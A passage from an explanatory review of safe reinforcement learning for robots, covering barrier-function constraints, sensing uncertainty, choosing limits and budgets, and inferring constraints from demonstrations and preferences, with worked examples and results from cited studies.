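When constraints are joined by AND, h is the smallest margin, and the formula reduces to the ordinary barrier inequality for each h_k. When they are joined by OR, h is the largest margin. For example, a robot might have to stay either to the left of a block or above it, with η = 1. If it is 2 metres clear on the left and 5 metres below the top, its left margin may fall by at most 2 metres per second, but its upper margin may fall by up to 9 metres per second, so the formula hardly restricts the condition that the robot isn't using.

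At the block's top left corner, both margins are zero, and the formula allows neither to fall. Only one condition has to hold, so the robot could safely slide right along the top of the block, but the formula forbids this until the robot has climbed a little. At such a tie, OR becomes as strict as AND, and the inequalities can conflict as they can under AND. The inequalities also apply to margins that are already negative, where an ordinary barrier guarantees nothing about which actions are available. Ong and colleagues leave to future work a full account of when the inequalities are feasible.

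The method scales well. In a simulated patrol, at least four of 11 robots had to stay in each of two L-shaped areas. Listing the acceptable combinations would have produced 5,448 cases, but the method needed only 132 inequalities, and the rule held throughout. Each robot has its own motors, so the inequalities for different robots restrict different actions, whereas many limits on a single arm restrict the same action and can conflict.

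### Limits on variables the agent can't see well

So far we have assumed that the agent knows its state exactly. If it doesn't, it has to stay further from its limits, and the extra distance can itself make the constraints incompatible.

Suppose the car's sensors report its position and speed half a second late. At 20 metres per second, it travels 10 metres in that time, so it has to start braking when the true distance is 50 metres instead of 40. If the distance reading may also be off by up to 2 metres and the speed reading by up to 1 metre per second, the car has to allow for a speed of 21 metres per second, and the total rises to about 57 metres. If the errors have no upper limit, as with normally distributed noise, no distance is completely safe.

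If an agent can't observe a variable at all, it has to assume the worst. Suppose the road is wet one day in ten. A car that can't detect the water has to brake 50 metres from the wall every day, because that is its stopping distance in the rain. If it waits until 40 metres, it hits the wall on every wet day, at about 9 metres per second. Training can't remove this trade-off, although memory sometimes helps. A car can learn about the road by tapping the brakes lightly, and a robot may be able to infer a motor's temperature from the torques it has recently used.

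The simulated arm that hit thickened pillars is an experimental example. It couldn't observe how thick the pillars were, so it needed a fixed safety margin, set by a penalty for coming close to them.

Another approach is to write constraints only on what the agent observes. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So et al., 2025) does this for groups of robots that detect only objects within a fixed radius. The robots were safe in nearly 100% of cases on tasks in three simulators, with the same settings throughout. That figure measures the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the limited sensing reduced safety or performance.

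A sensing radius also implies a speed limit, even on an empty road, because a car must be able to stop within that radius.

Allowances for uncertainty can also conflict with each other. A drone 0.7 metres wide can fit through a 1-metre gap with 0.15 metres to spare on each side. If its position reading may be wrong by up to 0.2 metres, the drone can fly further right to be sure of missing the left wall, or further left to be sure of missing the right wall, but it can't be sure of missing both.

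## Where do the limits and budgets come from?

Some limits come from the hardware and its surroundings. A motor's manufacturer publishes a maximum temperature, a gearbox has a rated torque, and a floor plan shows where the walls are. The designer can copy these numbers into the specification, perhaps with a margin for sensor error.

But staying within a rating protects only the rated part. An arm can stay within every rating of its motors and still move fast enough to injure someone. Other rules don't correspond to any rating. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that must not break the plates. A person would assume this without being told, so it is easy to leave out of a specification.

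### Limits set from behaviour

Simulated robots have no parts to wear out, so benchmarks often base limits on the robot's unconstrained behaviour. Tomilin and colleagues set each speed limit relative to the speed that an unconstrained agent with the same body reaches. This ensures that the limit is low enough to restrict the robot, but it also makes the limit depend on the training algorithm. If a better algorithm taught the Ant to run at 4 metres per second instead of 2.62, the limit at the hardest level would rise from 1.31 to 2. A crash at the new limit would have 2.3 times the energy, although the robot would be no sturdier.

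In the rare-penalty studies, HalfCheetah's speed limit ranges from 2.5 to 10, depending on the paper and the dataset. In *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, Yifru and Baheri (2024) used the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark's limit of 3.21. HalfCheetah's body is essentially the same each time, so these limits can't all be the speed at which it would start to break.

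These limits are still useful for testing whether an algorithm can obey a rule that conflicts with the reward, and the conflict can be severe. In experiments by Yifru and Baheri, an unconstrained HalfCheetah broke the 3.21 limit about 958 times per episode and earned a reward of 10,371. An agent given the limit broke it fewer than twice per episode and earned 2,676. The difference shows how much reward the agent lost by obeying the limit, but not how much harm the limit prevents.

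### Budgets as rates

Designers often choose budgets the same way. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier study that first ran an unconstrained agent to find the usual range of costs, then picked budgets to suit. Roy and colleagues propose using only 0-or-1 costs, which makes this step unnecessary. The expected total cost is then

J_C(π) = Z · P(violation)

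where P(violation) is the share of time spent in violation and Z is the sum of the discount factors, 1 + γ + γ² + … over the episode. Dividing the budget by Z turns it into a rate between 0 and 1. "At most 1% of the time" corresponds to a budget of 1 in an endless task with γ = 0.99, and to a budget of 10 in an undiscounted episode of 1,000 steps, but the designer only has to write 1%. In practice, Roy and colleagues average the cost over a batch of steps, so early and late steps count equally.

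A 0-or-1 cost C is also easy to reverse, because 1 − C records the opposite behaviour. "Look at the marker at least 90% of the time" becomes "look away at most 10% of the time". Negating the cost instead would turn a penalty into a bonus, and the agent might prolong the episode to collect more of it.

A rate also keeps its meaning when the designer changes the length of a time step. A budget of 25 steps allows 2.5 seconds of violations at 10 steps per second but 0.25 seconds at 100. A limit of 1% allows violations for the same share of the time in both cases.

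However, an agent can lower its violation rate without reducing its violations by waiting somewhere safe, since ten steps in lava are 10% of a 100-step trip but only 1% of a 1,000-step trip. A reward for finishing quickly discourages this. If each visit to the lava does damage, it would be better to limit the number of visits per trip. The designer still has to decide whether the acceptable rate is 1%, 0.1% or zero.

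### Choosing a budget afterwards

In a *budgeted problem*, the agent learns to behave under a range of budgets, and the user picks one after seeing the results. The budget is an input to the policy, much like the remaining budget in Sauté RL, and each training episode starts with a different one. A single network can then drive cautiously or quickly depending on its budget.

The results for the car on a line can be worked out by hand. If the budget caps the number of speeding steps on every trip, as in the table, the car's best plan is to hold speed 1 and accelerate only at the end.

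| Speeding steps allowed | Steps to goal | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 30 | 70 |
| 5 or 6 | 29 | 80 |
| 7 | 28 | 90 |
| 8 | 27 | 100 |
| 9 | 26 | 110 |
| 10 | 25 | 120 |
| 11 | 24 | 130 |
| 12 or more | 23 | 140 |

The first four speeding steps gain nothing, so a designer who guessed a budget of 4 would permit needless violations and might never notice without the table. If the budget had to hold only on average, the car could choose at random between the slowest and fastest trips. A budget of 5 would then give an average return of about 99 instead of 80.

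The drawback is that one network has to learn many behaviours, which takes more training and may make each of them worse. The table also shows only how the choice affects reward, so the user still has to judge how bad a speeding step is.

### One budget for every task

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, tested whether a single budget can suit different tasks. Their main experiments used Safety Gymnasium with a budget of 5 for three running robots, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. They then repeated the tests with a budget of 20 everywhere. These are the returns of a Lagrangian agent that received the true costs:

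| Task | Main budget | Return | Return with a budget of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

Quadrupling the running robots' budgets raised their returns by at most 7%. On Push and Button, the tighter budget sharply reduced returns for this agent and for the two best of three other methods. The third was already doing badly and got worse. Li and colleagues overstate the drop when they describe the returns as near zero, since the agent in the table kept 38% of its return on Push and 29% on Button. They conclude that a uniform budget is uninformative because it is too loose for easy tasks and too tight for hard ones.

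That is a fair argument about how to compare algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues instead set a budget of 25 on every task, and in several of their hardest settings the robots hardly moved. But a collision is just as harmful on a harder task. If the obstacles were people, a designer would have no reason to allow twice as many collisions on Button as on Goal, and would have to accept the low return at 20 to avoid the extra collisions.

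### Inferring a constraint from demonstrations

If nobody can write the constraint down, an algorithm may be able to infer it from recorded demonstrations by people or machines that already obey it. *Inverse constraint learning* starts with these demonstrations and a known reward, and searches for a constraint that explains why the demonstrators did not collect more reward. For example, if every recorded driver stays at speed 1 when full throttle would earn 70 more reward, speeds above 1 are probably forbidden.

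The method of Kim and colleagues alternates between two steps:

1. Train an agent to maximise reward under the current guess at the cost function c, with the demonstrators' own cost under c as its budget.
2. Choose a new c that gives high costs to the agents trained so far and low costs to the demonstrators.

Writing π_E for the demonstrators' policy and π_j for the agent from round j, the second step maximises

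Σ_j [J_c(π_j) − J_c(π_E)]

minus a term that keeps c from changing too abruptly. At first the agent speeds, so c penalises speeding. If the retrained agent finds some other shortcut that the demonstrators avoided, c comes to penalise that too. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, at least one of the guesses leads to a policy that earns at least as much as the demonstrators and violates the true constraint hardly more than they do.

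They tested this on a simulated ant with one constraint at a time. The first was a speed limit of 0.75, and the second was a slanted line that the ant had to stay on one side of. The demonstrations were 20 runs by agents trained with the true constraint. After ten rounds, the error in the learned constraint was 0.006 for speed and 0.000 for position, averaged over three training runs. A version of an earlier method had errors of 0.246 and 0.311.

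This accuracy depended on giving the learner the right variables in advance. The ant's state has about 30 variables, but the learner could use only velocity in the first test and only position in the second, and only in a linear formula, so it just had to find the numbers in that formula. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the demonstrators' actions, the learner no longer recovered the exact constraints, although its agents were as safe as the demonstrators and got more reward.

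### Why several tasks help

Demonstrations of one task leave most states unvisited, so a learner inferring constraints from them can't easily tell a forbidden state from one the demonstrators had no need to visit. It may therefore forbid everything the demonstrators didn't do. This does little harm on the original task but can make a new task impossible.

Kim and colleagues found that constraints learned from demonstrations were more accurate when a single constraint had to fit several tasks. They recorded demonstrations for ten different goals in a maze where the simulated ant could walk through walls but was penalized for it. From the data for one goal, the learner inferred walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and combining them also failed. When the learner had to find one constraint that fitted all ten tasks, it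 approximately recovered the maze. Having several goals helps because a path used for any of them can't cross a wall. It also helps to locate the walls, since a shortcut that would be useful for several goals but never appears in the data probably crosses one.

Identifying a constraint exactly takes far more data. According to Kim and colleagues' analysis, it requires as many distinct optimal demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action, and each demonstrator must be giving up reward to obey the constraint. Even the car on a line, with ten bands for each of its two variables and three possible accelerations, has 300 combinations. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too strong a goal and prove a weaker result, that a constraint learned from enough tasks will also work on average for new tasks of the same kind.

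### Learning only the numbers

In Yifru and Baheri's method, the designer writes the rule with its numbers missing, such as "the speed must never exceed u", and the algorithm learns u from runs labelled safe or unsafe. It starts with ten runs of each kind, finds the numbers that best separate them and trains an agent under the resulting rule. An expert then labels 50 of the new agent's runs, and the process repeats until enough of those runs are safe. In the experiments, a program that knew the true rule stood in for the expert.

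For HalfCheetah, this took about six rounds, or roughly 300 new labels. The learned limit was 3.35, slightly looser than the true 3.21, yet it classified every evaluation run correctly. This can happen if no evaluation run had a top speed between the two values, since every limit in that gap fits the labels equally well. To narrow the gap, someone has to label runs close to the true limit, and on a real robot some of those runs would violate it.

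Learning was harder with more unknown numbers. In a navigation task, the algorithm had to learn the coordinates of eight hazards, or 16 numbers. The learned rule misclassified 5.3% of runs. An agent trained with it accumulated a true cost of 24.3 per episode, compared with 4.9 for an agent that knew where the hazards were.

### Learning from comparisons

Li and colleagues don't ask for a formula at all. Their method, PbCRL, learns a cost function from pairs of episodes. For each pair, a label records which episode is safer and whether each of them is safe overall. The standard *Bradley–Terry model* turns estimated costs Ĉ₁ and Ĉ₂ into the probability that someone will judge the first episode safer:

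P = 1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ₁ − Ĉ₂))

Training adjusts the cost estimates until these probabilities fit the labels. It also pushes the estimates for safe episodes below zero and those for unsafe episodes above zero, so the budget becomes zero on the learned scale.

Rankings and safety labels don't determine how large each cost is, however, and the average cost depends on those sizes. Suppose nine episodes in ten have an estimated cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5. The average is −0.4, which is within budget. If the tenth has a cost of 20 instead, the average rises to 1.1, which is over budget, although the ranking and labels are the same. Li and colleagues found that the standard model tends to underestimate the rare, very high-cost episodes, so agents that satisfy the learned constraint still violate the true one.

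The remedy is a *dead zone*, in which training pushes the estimated costs of unsafe episodes above a positive number δ instead of just above zero. This stretches the upper end of the distribution. The table lists return, then true cost, both averaged over five training runs.

| Task (budget) | True costs known | Standard model | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 23.4 / 18.5 |
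| Push (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 3.2 / 34.9 |
| Button (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 9.0 / 50.8 | 8.7 / 37.5 |

PbCRL stayed within all three budgets, and the standard model exceeded them all. On the running tasks, PbCRL also stayed within budget, with returns 10–13% below those of the agent given the true costs.

But the designer must also choose δ, which directly affects safety. On Goal, the true cost fell from 28.1 at δ = 0 to 18.5 at δ = 1 and 16.5 at δ = 2. Li and colleagues could identify 1 as a good starting value because they could compare the true costs, which a designer who needs this method would not have. PbCRL does adjust δ during training, by matching the predicted share of unsafe episodes to the labelled share.

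The labels were also unusually good. A program generated them from the true costs, and the method used 20,000 queries per task. When Li and colleagues made 30% of the preference labels wrong on Goal, PbCRL's learned costs were slightly further from the true ones than the standard model's. People may also judge episodes by different criteria. In these tests, an episode of Button was "safe" if its cost was at most 40, but someone watching probably wouldn't call 40 collisions safe and 41 unsafe.

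### Learning a barrier from demonstrations

Demonstrators avoid both the unsafe region and the states that inevitably lead to it. A careful driver, for example, brakes well before a wall, so the recordings contain no states in which a crash is unavoidable. Yang and Sibai (2025) use this in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. They cite a proof that an ideal version of inverse constraint learning, given suitable demonstrations, finds all the states from which failure is unavoidable, which is the set a designer needs for a control barrier function.

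Their method requires the system's equations of motion and a simple controller that heads for the goal and ignores safety. It learns a constraint from where the demonstrators acted differently than this controller would have. It then uses the constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and trains a neural barrier function on those labels to filter the simple controller's actions. The table compares the resulting collision rates with those of a barrier trained on correct labels.

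| System | Learned labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, round obstacle | 0% | 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car with fixed speed, square obstacle | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor, avoiding the ground | 17.1% | 1.5% |

The method does nearly as well as with correct labels on the first three systems, which have two or three state variables, but much worse on the quadrotor, which has six. Part of that gap comes from a shortcut that tries actions from a coarse grid during training. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9.3%, still about six times the rate with correct labels. Two earlier ways of learning barriers from demonstrations had collision rates of 66% and 75% on the same task.

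A barrier learned this way also depends on the machine in the recordings. If rain lengthens the car's stopping distance, a designer who knows where the wall is can recalculate the braking rule, but the learned barrier doesn't separate the wall's position from how well the car brakes.

### Which variable were the demonstrators protecting?

The hardest problem arises when several variables move together. Suppose a delivery robot's motor settles at 20 °C above the air temperature for every metre per second of speed. All the recordings come from a warehouse at 20 °C, and the robot never exceeds 2 metres per second, at which point the motor is at 60 °C. The operators may have been limiting the speed to protect people or the temperature to protect the motor. Both limits fit the data perfectly, but they disagree once the air temperature changes:

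| Air temperature | Top speed if the rule is 2 m/s | Top speed if the rule is 60 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 2 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 20 °C | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 35 °C | 2 m/s (motor at 75 °C) | 1.25 m/s |

More recordings from the same warehouse won't help. Kim and colleagues point out that demonstration data can't distinguish between two constraints that differ only in states the demonstrators never visit. Small variations in temperature don't help much either. If the warehouse ranged from 18 to 22 °C, the temperature rule would imply top speeds between 1.9 and 2.1 metres per second, a difference that ordinary variation in driving could easily hide.

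Recording several tasks helps only if the tasks make the variables change independently. The ten goals in the maze worked because they sent the ant to different positions, and the constraint restricted position. Ten delivery routes through the same warehouse would leave speed and temperature as closely linked as before. Carrying a heavy load at low speed would be more informative, because the load heats the motor even though the robot moves slowly. If the operators let the motor reach 75 °C on such a trip, they can't have been enforcing a limit of 60 °C.

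None of the experiments above tests this problem. Kim and colleagues gave the ant's learner the right variables, and Yifru and Baheri wrote them into the rule. Li and colleagues gave their cost network 60 to 76 inputs on the navigation tasks, but measured the resulting costs and returns, not which inputs the network relied on. A network could do well on such tests by using a variable that is merely correlated with the dangerous one.

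When the designer can't tell which limit is real, enforcing both is the cautious choice. The robot can then move at up to 2 metres per second in the cold and 1.25 in the heat, which is safe under either explanation. But doing this for every variable confines the robot to what the demonstrators happened to do.

Asking the operators directly takes less effort. An engineer can show them a slow robot with a motor at 75 °C and a fast one with a motor at 40 °C, and ask which is breaking the rule. One answer could settle the question even if thousands of recordings can't. The engineer has to construct this comparison because episodes from the robot's ordinary operation would have the same correlation between speed and motor temperature as the recordings.

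A reward-seeking agent is also likely to break the correlation by itself. A motor takes time to heat up, so an agent that has learned only the temperature limit could sprint at 3 metres per second, pause to cool down and sprint again. It would never exceed 60 °C but would pass people at one and a half times the demonstrators' top speed.
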